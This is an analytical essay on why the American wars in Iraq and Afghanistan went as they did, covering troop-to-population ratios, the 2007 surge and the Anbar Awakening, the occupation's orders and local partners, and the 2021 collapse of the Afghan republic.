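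He then worked out how many soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants various governments had used. The United States has about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people at home. India had 5.7 per 1,000 in Punjab, where it was fighting Sikh militants, and the Americans had 6.6 in the Dominican Republic in 1965. Britain had about 20 in Northern Ireland and about 20 in Malaya in the early 1950s, during a communist insurgency.

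RAND's later work supported the same conclusion. A 2003 article by Quinlivan, quoted in OxBlog's *Three Not So Easy Pieces* (2003), reported that the force in Kosovo had also started at somewhat above 20 per 1,000 people. *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, 2003) introduced a RAND history of American operations from Germany to Iraq, which found that forces that were larger relative to the population tended to suffer fewer casualties. In December 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps put the figure of 20 per 1,000 into their counterinsurgency manual.

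Quinlivan had been more careful, calling his cases suggestive and saying that numbers were necessary but not sufficient. He also warned that the results did not always amount to success. Britain kept 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years before a peace process allowed it to reduce them. India defeated the Punjab insurgency with less than a third of that ratio, though human rights groups accused its forces of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. In Malaya, nearly two-thirds of the 111,000 people Quinlivan counted were police and special constables, so Britain reached 20 per 1,000 largely by recruiting locally.

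### The sum for Iraq and Afghanistan

A ratio of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 people would have required 540,000 in Iraq, which had about 27 million people in 2007, and 560,000 in Afghanistan, which had roughly 28 million in 2011. How far short the United States fell depends on whom one counts. Each row of the table adds people to the row above.

| Who counts | Iraq, late 2007 | Per 1,000 | Afghanistan, 2011 | Per 1,000 |
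| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American troops | 170,000 | 6.3 | 100,000 | 3.6 |
| Allied troops as well | 185,000 | 6.9 | 140,000 | 5.0 |
| Local soldiers and police as well | 545,000 | 20.2 | 440,000 | 15.7 |
| Armed contractors as well | 570,000 | 21.1 | 460,000 | 16.4 |

So the foreign armies supplied between a quarter and a third of what the rule requires, but in Iraq foreign and local forces together just reached it. The figures for Iraq rest mainly on the troop counts in *Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012), and they are generous because they include the Iraqi police. In September 2007 a commission appointed by Congress judged that Iraq's ordinary police could not protect neighbourhoods from insurgents, and that its National Police were ineffective and too sectarian to keep in their existing form. The Afghan figures include some soldiers who were on the payroll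 but did not exist. The Congressional Budget Office counted at least 190,000 contractors in and around Iraq in early 2008, about one for every soldier, but most of them should be left out of the total because they cooked, drove and repaired things.

Many soldiers do support work. *Troop Levels in Stability Operations* excluded them and put the number of American combat troops in Iraq at about 60,000, or 2.2 for every 1,000 Iraqis. That is slightly fewer than the number of police officers for every 1,000 Americans.

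However, dividing the number of troops by the whole population understates how many troops there were per person in the most violent areas. In 2006, 25 of Iraq's 111 districts accounted for 90 per cent of the recorded violence, and commanders could leave the quiet Kurdish north with almost no troops.

Could the United States have supplied 20 per 1,000 by itself? Quinlivan's work on rotation suggests that it could not, at least for long. If a fraction *f* of an army is abroad at any time and each tour lasts *T* months, a soldier gets

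*T* × (1/*f* − 1)

months at home between tours. With a fifth of the army abroad on six-month tours, he gets 24 months, in which he has to recover, retrain for ordinary war and prepare to go back. With a third of it abroad he gets only 12. On the 24-month cycle an army therefore needs five soldiers for every one in the country. In his 2003 article Quinlivan put Iraq's population at 25 million and its requirement at 500,000 foreign troops, drawn from a pool of 2.5 million. The entire active-duty American military, including its sailors and pilots, had about 1.4 million people. He concluded that Iraq urgently needed its own security forces.

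### Does the ratio predict who wins?

Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), using data he had gathered on 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War. He compared the number of troops per inhabitant in each campaign's area with the campaign's outcome. Governments with more troops per inhabitant did somewhat better on average, but he found no reliable threshold, at 20 per 1,000 or anywhere else, above which a government could expect to win or below which it was bound to lose.

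This correlation could understate the effect of troops if they, like armoured vehicles, go mostly to the hardest wars, or overstate it if the governments that can raise large forces also have enough support to win anyway. Still, if 20 per 1,000 were a real dividing line, some sign of it should appear in 171 cases.

The Dupuy Institute, a military research group, returned to the measure Quinlivan had rejected, the ratio of soldiers to insurgents. In its 83 cases since the Second World War, governments with more than ten soldiers and police for each insurgent nearly always won. This ratio is hard to use in planning because an army can't count insurgents it can't identify. A ratio of ten to one may also be partly the result of winning, since a losing insurgency shrinks as its members go home or change sides.

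Woodford's 2016 review, *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, found that recent studies generally agree that more manpower goes with better outcomes. This is not very useful to a planner, who can infer that 30,000 extra soldiers would probably help, but not whether they would help enough.

### Why did violence fall in Iraq in 2007?

The United States sent 30,000 extra soldiers to Iraq in 2007. President Bush announced the increase in January and put General David Petraeus in command. Petraeus used new outposts and foot patrols to protect Iraqi civilians. In May, insurgents and militias killed 126 American soldiers, the most in any month that year, and more than 1,700 civilians died. In December, they killed 23 American soldiers, and about 500 civilians died. Violence stayed low for almost four years.

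Many people credit the surge, meaning the extra troops together with the new methods. They argue that earlier American offensives failed because insurgents moved from the places the Americans cleared to places they could not cover, and that the surge provided enough troops to cover far more of those places.

Others credit the Anbar Awakening. In autumn 2006 Sunni tribesmen around Ramadi, the capital of Anbar province, turned against al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch and began to work with the American brigade there. The Americans paid similar groups across central Iraq about $300 a month per fighter and called them the Sons of Iraq. By the end of 2007 they had 100,000 members, many of them former insurgents. If insurgents stopped shooting because the Americans paid them and agreed to a truce, the reinforcements may have done little to reduce the violence.

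A grimmer explanation for the fall in violence is that Sunnis and Shias had finished driving each other out of Baghdad's mixed neighbourhoods. The journalist Patrick Cockburn wrote, with deliberate exaggeration, that "the killing stopped because there was no one left to kill". Once each sect had large areas to itself, it could defend them and no longer needed to strike its neighbours first.

Biddle and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They used 193,264 military reports of violent incidents between February 2004 and December 2008, along with records of civilian deaths. They also interviewed seventy American and allied officers, who between them had served in 22 of the 25 most violent districts.

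Sectarian separation was the weakest explanation for the fall in violence. Anbar was among the most violent provinces in 2005 and 2006, but it was almost entirely Sunni, so it had almost no mixed population to separate. Violence also began to fall in Sunni districts eight months before it fell in mixed ones. Officers in Baghdad said that once Shia militiamen had driven the Sunnis out of a mixed district, they used it as a base to attack the purely Sunni district next door. More than 1.5 million people had lived in one continuous Sunni area in the west of the city, and by mid-2007 the militias had taken perhaps half of it. When the violence fell, they could still have attacked the other half.

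The blog Musings on Iraq's *Critique of “Testing The Surge”* (2012) objected that the paper misread the Baghdad fighting as an unrelenting battle for territory. The paper's account of Baghdad does rest on foreign officers' memories, with no Iraqi interviews to check them against. But the evidence from Anbar does not depend on that account.

Biddle and colleagues argue against the idea that the Awakening was enough by pointing to four earlier attempts by Sunnis to change sides, all of which failed. The Albu Nimr, a larger tribe than the one that later led the Awakening, approached the Americans in early 2004 and got a Special Forces detachment of a dozen men. Al-Qaeda killed many of the tribesmen and the rest dispersed. In 2005 al-Qaeda drove a tribal force called the Hamza Brigade out of al-Qaim, on the Syrian border. The Desert Protectors, a militia that American commandos raised in the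 same town that autumn, mostly disbanded after the coalition insisted that members serve away from home. The last attempt, the Anbar People's Council, began in November 2005 with seventeen tribal elders and many former insurgents. In January 2006 a bomb at one of its police recruitment drives killed seventy people. By the end of that month al-Qaeda had killed almost half of the elders, and the group had broken up.

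These earlier groups had wanted to get rid of al-Qaeda as much as the tribesmen in Ramadi did, but the tribesmen had an American commander, Colonel Sean MacFarland, who was already using methods like Petraeus's and could protect them. Al-Qaeda still killed their leader, Sheikh Sattar, in 2007, but by then the movement was big enough to survive his death.

To test whether the surge would have worked without the Sons of Iraq, Biddle and colleagues looked at 38 areas where the officers could say when the Sons of Iraq had started work. They expressed each area's monthly incidents as a percentage of its worst month, and measured how fast that percentage changed in the three months before and after the start date. If the surge was already working, violence should have been falling quickly before the Sons of Iraq appeared. On average, it fell by 2.5 percentage points a month before the start date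 and 5.8 points a month afterwards. If violence had kept falling at about the earlier rate, Iraq would have been no calmer when the last surge brigade left in July 2008 than it was in mid-2006.

Military defeat does not explain why insurgents joined the Sons of Iraq, because violence in these areas was still at 97 per cent of its pre-surge level when the group started work. Its members could then tell the Americans where the remaining fighters slept and stored their bombs, which hardly anyone had been willing to do before. As the Sunni threat shrank, Shias needed militias less for protection, and American brigades were free to fight those militias. Muqtada al-Sadr, who led the largest, declared a ceasefire in August 2007. Biddle and colleagues conclude that neither the surge nor the Awakening would have worked without the other.

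This is probably right, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the average suggests. Violence fell faster after the Sons of Iraq arrived in 24 of the 38 areas, and a coin tossed 38 times gives 24 or more heads about one time in fourteen. In 19 areas violence was still rising when they arrived, and it then fell in all of them, but an area near its worst month is likely to improve soon anyway. The pattern held when Biddle and colleagues tried other time periods, from one month to twelve. The four failed attempts seem more persuasive than the averages, because they show the same idea failing for lack of protection.

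Researchers also disagree about when violence began to fall. In *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, Minkov and Tikuisis used the same type of military data and found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. Biddle and colleagues date the downturn in total incidents to May 2007, three months after the first extra brigade deployed. If Minkov and Tikuisis are right, the surge cannot have started the decline, though it may have kept it going.

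Troop numbers alone are the least likely cause of the fall in violence in Iraq in 2007. The total, including Iraqi forces, grew by less than 15 per cent, and more than half of the added men were Iraqis whom few people trusted to fight. Whether the increase took Iraq past the rule's threshold of 20 per 1,000 people depends on the population estimate. With 27 million Iraqis, the ratio rose from 17.7 to 20.2, so a supporter of the rule could argue that crossing the threshold reduced the violence. With the 30 million that Biddle and colleagues assume, the ratio stayed below 20.

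In Diyala province, north-east of Baghdad, troops did bring violence down without much help from former insurgents. From November 2007 the coalition sent about 25,000 American and 50,000 Iraqi troops into parts of the province, and violence fell steeply. Troop density there was more than three times the national average. Matching it across Iraq would have required more than 1.6 million soldiers and police.

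### Why the Afghan surge did not last

President Obama tried something similar in Afghanistan. He sent 21,000 more troops in early 2009 and another 30,000 that December, which brought the American force to about 100,000 by the second half of 2010. When he announced the December increase, he also said withdrawals would begin in July 2011. Many of the new troops went to the southern provinces of Helmand and Kandahar, where the Taliban were strongest.

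In February 2010 some 15,000 coalition and Afghan troops launched an offensive around Marjah, a farming district in Helmand with perhaps 80,000 people. Even if only half of them went to Marjah itself, there were more than 90 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, over four times the standard. General McChrystal, who by then commanded the whole war, said he had a "government in a box" ready to install there. Three months later he was calling Marjah a "bleeding ulcer", because Taliban fighters still lived in the district and were intimidating people who worked with the new officials. The Marines eventually made it much safer, but by early 2016, after they had left, the Taliban held most of it again.

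The same thing happened in much of the south. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, a watchdog set up by Congress, concluded in *Stabilization* (2018) that successes in Afghan districts rarely lasted after coalition troops left.

Biddle and colleagues had warned that nothing like the Awakening was happening in Afghanistan. The United States paid for village defence forces, such as the Afghan Local Police, and some officials hoped these would turn the war as the Sons of Iraq had. But the Sons of Iraq included whole insurgent units that had changed sides under their own commanders. The Afghan Local Police were mostly villagers with a little training, so recruiting them did not take any Taliban out of the fighting, and they knew much less than the Sons of Iraq had about who the insurgents were.

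The Taliban also had less reason to change sides. Iraqi Sunnis were losing Baghdad to Shia militias that were never going to leave, and an alliance with the Americans offered some protection. The Taliban faced no comparable enemy. Their leaders were safe in Pakistan and knew when the Americans would start to leave. The surge in Iraq had a time limit too, but it only had to last long enough to protect people who had already decided to switch.

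### Was Iraq lost in the planning?

Troop numbers are one of many decisions that critics blame for what happened in Iraq. Others include the failure to stop the looting of Baghdad, the dissolution of the Iraqi army, the ban on members of Saddam's Baath party holding public jobs, and the quarrels with allies who might have sent troops. Many of these critics think the United States had a real chance in April 2003 and wasted it.

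In *Revisions in Need of Revising*, a study for the US Army War College, Hendrickson and Tucker (2005) accepted that most of these were mistakes. But they argued that the worst problems (lawlessness, the insurgency and hatred between communities) came from breaking the Iraqi state, and that no plan could have avoided them.

Their argument about troops is largely that the army could not have sustained a much larger force. Keeping 108,000 to 150,000 Americans in Iraq already stretched the army and forced it to rely heavily on reservists. The army might have started with 300,000 or 400,000, but only if most of them went home by autumn 2003, when the insurgency was just beginning. Allies could not have filled the gap, because most were democracies whose voters opposed the war. The army later sustained the surge partly by lengthening tours from twelve months to fifteen.

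They apply similar reasoning to the looting. They blame commanders for giving the division that took Baghdad no orders for what to do next. But looters were active from Mosul to Basra, Saddam had released some 100,000 criminals before the war, and any plan would have left a gap between the fall of the police state and the arrival of enough troops to replace it. They also doubt that the old army could have kept order, since its units had dissolved on their own and it is unclear who would have led them. Their lesson is "don't do it at all".

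The best reply is that smaller measures were possible and would have helped. Hendrickson and Tucker concede that a better plan could have saved the main ministries, which an occupier needs to govern. American forces also left many ammunition dumps unguarded for months while insurgents were arming themselves. The United States could perhaps have recalled at least part of the Iraqi army. Colonel Paul Hughes, an American officer in Baghdad, later said he was working with Iraqi officers who had registered more than 100,000 soldiers for payment when the order to dissolve the army arrived.

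The events of 2007 also count against the most pessimistic version of their argument, which they made more than a year before the surge. With about a fifth more troops and better methods, the same American army helped cut killings in the same broken country by roughly 90 percent from their late-2006 level. Some of this work could have started earlier, since the Albu Nimr tribe asked for help in 2004 and protecting one tribe would not have taken 400,000 soldiers.

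However, most of the Sunni insurgency changed sides only after a year of civil war, in which Shia militias took much of Sunni Baghdad. In 2004 few Sunnis had reason to think they needed protection from anyone but the Americans. The deals they made in 2007 were with American officers, and many of their leaders asked those officers to keep the Iraqi army and police out of their areas. So even the most successful part of the war left them as wary of the government in Baghdad as before.

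## Why did the governments built under occupation not hold?

An occupier needs local people to do most of the work of governing, even while its own troops are still there. Foreign soldiers cannot read the land records or judge a dispute over a well, and their tours usually last about a year or less. The Americans therefore spent much of both wars building local governments and armies to take over from them. Iraq's army collapsed across the north in 2014 and Afghanistan's collapsed in 2021, although both were officially far larger than the forces that beat them.

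### Why money did not buy reform

The occupier and its local partner have the same enemy but different goals. The occupier wants a government honest and competent enough to survive without help, while the partner wants to stay in power through the next year, and perhaps to stay alive. He keeps power by giving jobs, contracts and police commands to people who might otherwise turn on him. A police chief chosen on merit owes him nothing, and a capable general might overthrow him. The reforms that the United States wanted would often have removed the patronage that held his coalition together.

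The Americans paid for so much that they could have threatened to stop, but the threat would have been hard to believe. Suppose, in made-up units, that a reformed partner is worth 10 to the Americans, a corrupt one 4, and no partner 0, because the insurgents would then take the capital. If the Americans tell the partner to reform or lose his aid and he refuses, they can carry out the threat and get 0, or keep paying and get 4. He knows this too, so he can safely refuse. The threat becomes believable only when the Americans no longer much mind losing him, and by then they are probably leaving.

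In 2007 Bush said he had told Nuri al-Maliki, Iraq's prime minister, that America's commitment was not open-ended. Congress then wrote 18 benchmarks for Iraq into law, including progress on sharing oil revenue and on easing the ban on Baathists. In September the Government Accountability Office found that Iraq had met three and partly met four. The United States kept sending troops and money anyway, because violence had begun to fall and few people in Washington wanted to risk stopping.

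Threats do sometimes work. In *The Forgotten Front* (2017), the political scientist Walter Ladwig compared American support for governments fighting insurgents in the Philippines, South Vietnam and El Salvador. He found that those governments did more of what Washington asked when it attached conditions to aid than when it gave aid freely in the hope of goodwill. But the United States officially had only 55 military trainers in El Salvador, so it could have walked away much more easily than from Iraq, where it had 150,000 soldiers.

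Whether a government complies with an occupier's demands also depends on what the occupier asks for. In late 2006, American officials threatened to withhold money unless Afghanistan agreed to expand its police from 60,000 to 82,000, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). Kabul agreed to the expansion, which benefited the government by giving it 22,000 more jobs to hand out at foreign expense.

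### The first two orders in Iraq

Paul Bremer, who ran the Coalition Provisional Authority, began by removing most of the people who might have become America's partners. His first order, on 16 May 2003, dismissed everyone in the top four ranks of the Baath party from public jobs and barred them from returning. It also removed even ordinary full members of the party from the top three layers of management at every ministry, state company, university and hospital.

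Bremer expected the order to affect about 20,000 people, but later estimates run as high as 100,000. Many had joined the Baath Party because their careers required it. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time of the order, wrote in his memoirs that the purge included about 40,000 schoolteachers. The order allowed exceptions, but Bremer put Iraqi politicians in charge of enforcing it, led by Ahmed Chalabi, a returned exile who applied it broadly. Bremer later said that handing over enforcement was a mistake.

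Bremer's second order, a week later, dissolved the armed forces, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. The armed forces alone had about 385,000 members. Soldiers at first got a single final payment. Senior Baathists got nothing, and the order presumed that officers of colonel's rank and above were senior Baathists. Former soldiers protested outside Bremer's headquarters, and on 18 June American troops shot two of them dead. Within days the Authority announced monthly payments of $50 to $150 for most former soldiers.

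The orders helped the insurgency by taking income and standing from men who knew how to use explosives, at a time when many ammunition dumps were unguarded. Sunnis had held most of the senior posts, so many concluded that the new Iraq had no place for them. Some former officers became very useful to the insurgents. Christoph Reuter reported in *Der Spiegel* (2015) that a former colonel in air defence intelligence, known as Haji Bakr, had drawn up the Islamic State's plans for spying on and taking over Syrian towns.

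It is harder to establish how much the orders contributed to the insurgency. They probably made it larger and more skilled, but they are unlikely to have created it. The army had already gone home, as Hendrickson and Tucker pointed out, and the payments soon restored some of the soldiers' income. Sunnis had also lost control of the state in April, before Bremer signed the orders in May.

They left the Americans without an Iraqi army when fighting began. In April 2004 a battalion of the new army refused to join the American assault on Fallujah, and its soldiers said they had not enlisted to fight other Iraqis.

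### How Maliki's army lost Mosul

Maliki became prime minister in 2006 as a compromise among the Shia parties. Saddam's government had sentenced him to death in absentia for belonging to Dawa, an underground Islamist party, and he worried for years that Baathist officers would stage a coup. He sent the army against Shia militias in Basra in 2008, so he was not simply their partisan. But he took personal control of the chain of command, dealing directly with officers in the field and giving key posts to men loyal to him.

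The Sons of Iraq were an early test of how Maliki would treat Sunnis. When the Americans transferred responsibility for these fighters to Baghdad, the government promised to put a fifth of them in the security forces and find civilian work for the rest. By mid-2010 it had offered government jobs to fewer than half. The Americans credited these men with the fall in violence, but Maliki saw them as tens of thousands of armed Sunnis, many of whom had recently been trying to overthrow his government.

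In the March 2010 election, a coalition with broad Sunni support won 91 seats and Maliki's won 89. Maliki remained prime minister after nine months of bargaining, with American backing, by promising to share power, but for much of the next term he also ran the defence and interior ministries. On 19 December 2011, a day after the last American convoy left, his government issued an arrest warrant for the Sunni vice-president, Tariq al-Hashimi, on charges of running death squads. A year later, a raid on the Sunni finance minister's bodyguards set off mass protests. In April 2013, security forces attacked a protest camp at Hawija and killed more than forty people.

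The Islamic State attacked Mosul in early June 2014 with perhaps 1,500 men. Ned Parker and colleagues reported for Reuters that October that the city was supposed to have almost 25,000 soldiers and police but had 10,000 at best. Many of the others were paying their officers part of their salaries for permission to stay home. After several days of fighting, two of the army's most senior generals withdrew across the river at night. Soldiers who heard about it assumed their commanders had fled, took off their uniforms and left. The city fell on 10 June. Maliki's successor, Haider al-Abadi, announced later that year that he had found 50,000 nonexistent soldiers in four divisions.

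Maliki's rule explains only part of this. The civil war in Syria gave the Islamic State territory, recruits and weapons, which would have made it dangerous under any Iraqi prime minister. Still, even the soldiers who were present outnumbered the attackers several times over. They were defending a mostly Sunni city where many residents saw them as a hostile sectarian force, so they had little reason to expect help or information.

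### The Afghan republic and its money

Afghanistan's constitution of January 2004 gave the president a great deal of power over a country that the central government had rarely controlled. He appointed every provincial governor, and the central government also chose the police chiefs and district governors. Provincial councils were elected but had little authority. There were good reasons for this at the time, since many Afghans feared that regional self-government would mean rule by warlords. But it left anyone who lost a presidential election with almost no power, and it made the president responsible for bad policing even in distant districts.

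Both leading candidates claimed to have won Afghanistan's presidential election in 2014. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, negotiated a settlement under which Ashraf Ghani became president and Abdullah Abdullah got a post that the constitution did not mention. They ran against each other again in 2019, when perhaps 10 per cent of eligible voters took part. In March 2020 they held rival inaugurations on the same day in Kabul, as SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) recounts.

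Foreign donors paid for most of the Afghan state. In 2020 they gave the government about $8.6 billion, almost four times what it raised itself. SIGAR had earlier cited estimates that a country can usefully absorb aid worth 15 to 45 per cent of its economy. In both 2007 and 2010 the American reconstruction budget alone was larger than Afghanistan's economy, although much of that money never entered the country.

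Aid on this scale causes corruption because it arrives faster than anyone can check what it buys. American officers and officials also had reasons to spend it quickly. SIGAR found that the army often judged commanders by how much they had disbursed. The agency's 2021 review, *What We Need to Learn*, concluded that the US government had treated Afghanistan as if war had left it ready for Western institutions, when it already had a political system based on patronage. Powerful Afghans used the aid to expand that patronage greatly.

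Kabul Bank, the country's biggest private bank, handled the salaries of Afghan soldiers and police. Its owners and their friends, including a brother of President Hamid Karzai and a brother of his vice-president, took about $982 million in loans that they did not intend to repay. The bank almost collapsed in 2010. That summer Afghan police arrested Mohammad Zia Salehi, an aide to Karzai, after a wiretap recorded him asking for a bribe. Karzai had him released within hours. The *New York Times* then reported that the CIA had been paying Salehi, whom other American agencies had helped to arrest.

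The Americans also relied on strongmen whose abuses went beyond corruption. Abdul Raziq, the police commander in Kandahar, was accused of torture and of killing prisoners. Dan Bolger, a former American general, told SIGAR that there was "absolute security" where Raziq was in charge, because he killed anyone who crossed him. American special forces mentored Raziq's men, who were paid with American money. Other strongmen got the coalition to attack their personal rivals, which drove Pashtun villagers towards the Taliban. General Nick Carter, a British officer, recalled Gul Agha Sherzai, a governor of Kandahar, doing this.

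Removing such men was dangerous too. Karzai had kept the strongmen on his side and let them steal. Ghani wanted a modern state run by educated young officials, and he forced more than a hundred generals into retirement for skimming money from army contracts. When the warlord who commanded the police in Uruzgan died in 2015, tribal elders asked Ghani to appoint his brother, but Ghani refused. Over the following months, the police changed sides and the province lost nearly 200 security posts to the Taliban, according to SIGAR. By doing some of what the Americans had been asking for, Ghani lost allies he could not replace.

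### Soldiers who did not exist

The United States appropriated nearly $90 billion for Afghan security forces, and in the summer of 2021 President Biden put their strength at 300,000. Some of these men existed only on the payroll. Khalid Payenda, the former acting finance minister, later said there were at most 40,000 to 50,000 real soldiers and police. He had fallen out with President Ghani and left the country days before the government fell, so his figure may well be too low. But the official figures were not believable either. On 14 August, when the Taliban held most of the country, the payroll listed 112,924 police and recorded 93.5 per cent of them as present for duty.

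Corruption also hurt the soldiers who actually served. Afghan fuel companies inflated the price of American-funded contracts by more than $200 million, and one bribed army personnel to hide that it had never delivered 11 million litres of fuel. Some police at the front went months without pay. Soldiers had seen the American presence as a guarantee that their government would pay them.

The Americans had also built an Afghan force that could not work without them. They modelled it on their own, with air support, helicopters to evacuate the wounded and a computerised supply system, though most recruits could not read. Since American units were better at these tasks, they often did them themselves, and the Afghans got less practice. The air force was the government's greatest advantage over the Taliban, but nobody expected it to be self-sufficient before 2030. The American contractors who maintained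 its aircraft began to leave in May 2021.

Even so, Afghans were willing to fight. About 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police died in the war, compared with roughly 2,450 Americans, according to the Washington Examiner's *US-backed former Afghan government was ‘a white collar criminal enterprise’*.

### The Taliban's refuge in Pakistan

The Taliban's leaders could wait for the republic to weaken because most of them lived in Pakistan. The early years of the war were quiet, accounting for only a tenth of American deaths according to the historian Carter Malkasian. During those years the movement rebuilt itself around Quetta, a Pakistani city about three hours' drive from Kandahar. Its fighters could cross the border to rest, train and recover from wounds, and American ground troops could not follow them.

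Pakistan, officially an American ally, was another partner with aims of its own. Its generals feared an Afghan government friendly to India and saw the Taliban as insurance against one. They arrested some al-Qaeda leaders and, in 2010, the Taliban's deputy leader, Abdul Ghani Baradar, but they never closed the Taliban's sanctuary in Pakistan. Washington could not press them very hard, because most of its supplies for landlocked Afghanistan came by road from the port of Karachi. When American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post in November 2011, Pakistan shut the road for seven months. The United States nevertheless gave Pakistan more than $30 billion between the start of the war and 2018.

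Refuge in Pakistan would have helped the Taliban much less without Afghan villagers who were willing to feed them or too frightened to refuse, so *Reflections on Afghanistan* (E-International Relations, 2021) overstates Pakistan's role when it says that Pakistan won the war. But a sanctuary combined with foreign aid is a serious obstacle for any government, as Lyall and Wilson found.

### How the republic fell in 2021

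American negotiators did much to weaken the Afghan government before the last troops left. The Doha agreement of February 2020 committed Kabul, which had not signed it, to release up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners in exchange for 1,000 of its own people. Ghani protested that the prisoners were one of his last bargaining chips. Washington threatened to withhold aid, and he gave way because the threat had become credible now that the Americans were leaving. According to press reports that SIGAR cites, most of the released men went back to the Taliban. One of them led the attack on the capital of Helmand in July 2021.

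The United States also cut back its air strikes, after carrying out 7,423 in 2019. With fewer strikes, the Taliban could gather large forces and surround one outpost at a time. The government had thousands of small checkpoints that could not support one another. American officers had long wanted to consolidate them, but Afghan leaders feared that abandoning territory would look like defeat, particularly to the ethnic group living there.

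Even then, Ghani did not quite believe that the Americans would go. American officials had attended his inauguration in 2020 and stayed away from Abdullah's. Thomas Barfield, an anthropologist who has studied Afghanistan for decades, told SIGAR that this encouraged Ghani to refuse any compromise with his rivals, because he believed the Americans would step in if things got bad enough. Ghani kept replacing commanders, often with loyalists, and was still presenting a six-month plan for recovery on 1 August 2021.

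| Date in 2021 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 14 April | Biden announces that all American troops will leave by 11 September. |
| May | The Taliban overrun six army bases in Baghlan province, where at least 200 soldiers surrender. In four other provinces, 26 bases and outposts surrender after private talks. |
| 2 July | The Americans leave Bagram, their main air base. |
| Mid-July | The Taliban control about half of Afghanistan's districts, many of which gave up without resistance. |
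| 6 August | Zaranj is the first provincial capital to fall. Soldiers and officials flee to Iran. |
| Early August | Seven northern provinces fall in five days. |
| 15 August | Ghani flees and the Taliban enter Kabul. Six of the army's seven corps have surrendered or dissolved. |

Each surrender made the next one more likely. A garrison commander who expected relief could reasonably hold out. Once the neighbouring district had surrendered, the road was closed, the Taliban had more men free to attack him and he had less reason to expect help. The Taliban, often working through local elders, offered to let his soldiers go home if they left their weapons. If he was going to accept, he was better off doing so early, before the Taliban stopped offering terms. Sami Sadat, the general who commanded in Helmand, told SIGAR that the Doha agreement had put the average soldier into "survival mode", ready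 to listen to such deals.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this mechanism in 1978 with an example about riots. An Afghan version would have 100 garrisons, each of which surrenders once a certain number of others have. The first surrenders without waiting for any others, the second after one surrender, the third after two, and so on, until all 100 have fallen. If the second commander instead waits for two surrenders, the first garrison falls and the other 99 hold. The two armies are almost identical, and an inspector who visited every post beforehand would probably rate them the same.

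This helps explain why American forecasts were so inaccurate. In June 2021 American intelligence agencies reportedly thought the government might fall six months after the troops left. They knew about the corruption and the ghost soldiers, but the timing depended on what each Afghan commander believed about the others, and those beliefs changed within days. The Taliban worked hard to change them, and videos of surrenders reached soldiers' phones almost immediately.

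Some Afghan politicians suspected a conspiracy instead. Atta Mohammad Noor, a northern leader, told SIGAR that the government had let provinces fall to punish its rivals there. Ghani did neglect the north, but his forces would likely have collapsed without any order to surrender. One commander reached Kabul on 14 August with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city. The next day he heard that the president had fled, and everyone who could fly an aircraft left for Tajikistan or Uzbekistan.

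### Leaders with two masters

Alexander Downes, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that this kind of failure is normal. For *Catastrophic Success* (2021), he compiled every case between 1816 and 2011 in which one state removed another's leader, about 120 leaders in all. According to the Institute for Security and Conflict Studies, which he co-directs, his results show that regime change makes civil war more likely and the new leader more likely to lose power violently. It does not make conflict between the two states less likely. In a 2011 essay, Downes wrote that more than 40 per cent of the countries concerned had a civil war within ten years.

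World BEYOND War's *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure* quotes two explanations for why governments installed by foreigners can fail. The first is military disintegration, in which the defeated army breaks up and its members scatter with their weapons and start an insurgency. The second is the problem of competing principals, in which the new leader has to satisfy both the foreigners who installed him and his own people, who want different things. He risks a revolt at home if he obeys the foreigners, and a quarrel with the power that protects him if he listens to his people instead.

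Countries that suffer invasion and regime change may already be less stable than others, in which case the civil wars might have happened anyway. Downes tries to account for this by matching these countries with similar ones that kept their rulers, and by comparing successful attempts at regime change with failed ones. He concludes that the intervention itself causes much of the damage. Such comparisons cannot remove the problem completely, because intervening governments know things about their targets that are not in the data. His averages also include successes such as West Germany and Japan.

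Iraq in 2003 is a clear case of military disintegration. Afghanistan fits less well, because four fairly quiet years followed after the Taliban's army scattered in 2001. An explanation of the later war must also include the sanctuary and the conduct of the strongmen. But Karzai clearly had the problem of two masters. He depended on American troops but denounced their air strikes and night raids because Afghans hated them, and in 2013 he refused to sign the agreement that would let the troops stay. Ghani signed it the day after he took office. He satisfied the Americans for longer but had much less support at home.

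Maliki is a problem for the theory. An elected parliament chose him, so he was not an imposed leader in the ordinary sense, although he did have to satisfy both Washington and the Shia parties. The departure of American troops in 2011 should have eased his dilemma, but he treated Sunnis worse afterward. The Americans had apparently been restraining him, and once they left he could follow his own interests as a politician who depended on Shia votes and feared a coup.

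### Could better decisions have saved the Afghan republic?

If Downes is right, the Americans were likely to fail almost whatever they did. The Atlantic Council's *The six strategic mistakes that led to US defeat in Afghanistan* (2026) argues instead that the defeat looks more like the result of American decisions than something inevitable. The former officials SIGAR interviewed were divided. Several thought success had never been likely, though some of them had helped run the war, and failures look more predictable in hindsight.

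The most promising alternative was to make peace with the Taliban at the start. *Snatching Defeat from the Jaws of Victory* (2023), a working paper from Tufts University, argues that the most damaging assumption in American policy was that the Taliban and al-Qaeda were allies with the same aims. Al-Qaeda wanted a worldwide holy war, while the Taliban cared mainly about Afghanistan. In December 2001 some Taliban leaders discussed surrender with Karzai, but Rumsfeld rejected any deal that would let the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, live freely in Kandahar. The Bonn conference did not include the Taliban. Douglas Lute, who later managed both wars from the White House, told SIGAR that this "set the fuse" for the fall of Kabul.

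Ronald Neumann, a former ambassador to Kabul, replied that the war looked won in 2002 and that nobody could have been expected to foresee the return of a movement that had practically dissolved. A Lawfare article disputes this kind of defence, pointing out that people identified many of the mistakes at the time. Reconciliation was probably worth trying, but it might have failed because the men who talked to Karzai could not necessarily speak for everyone who later fought. It would also have meant giving the Taliban a share of power, which the United States was fighting to prevent.

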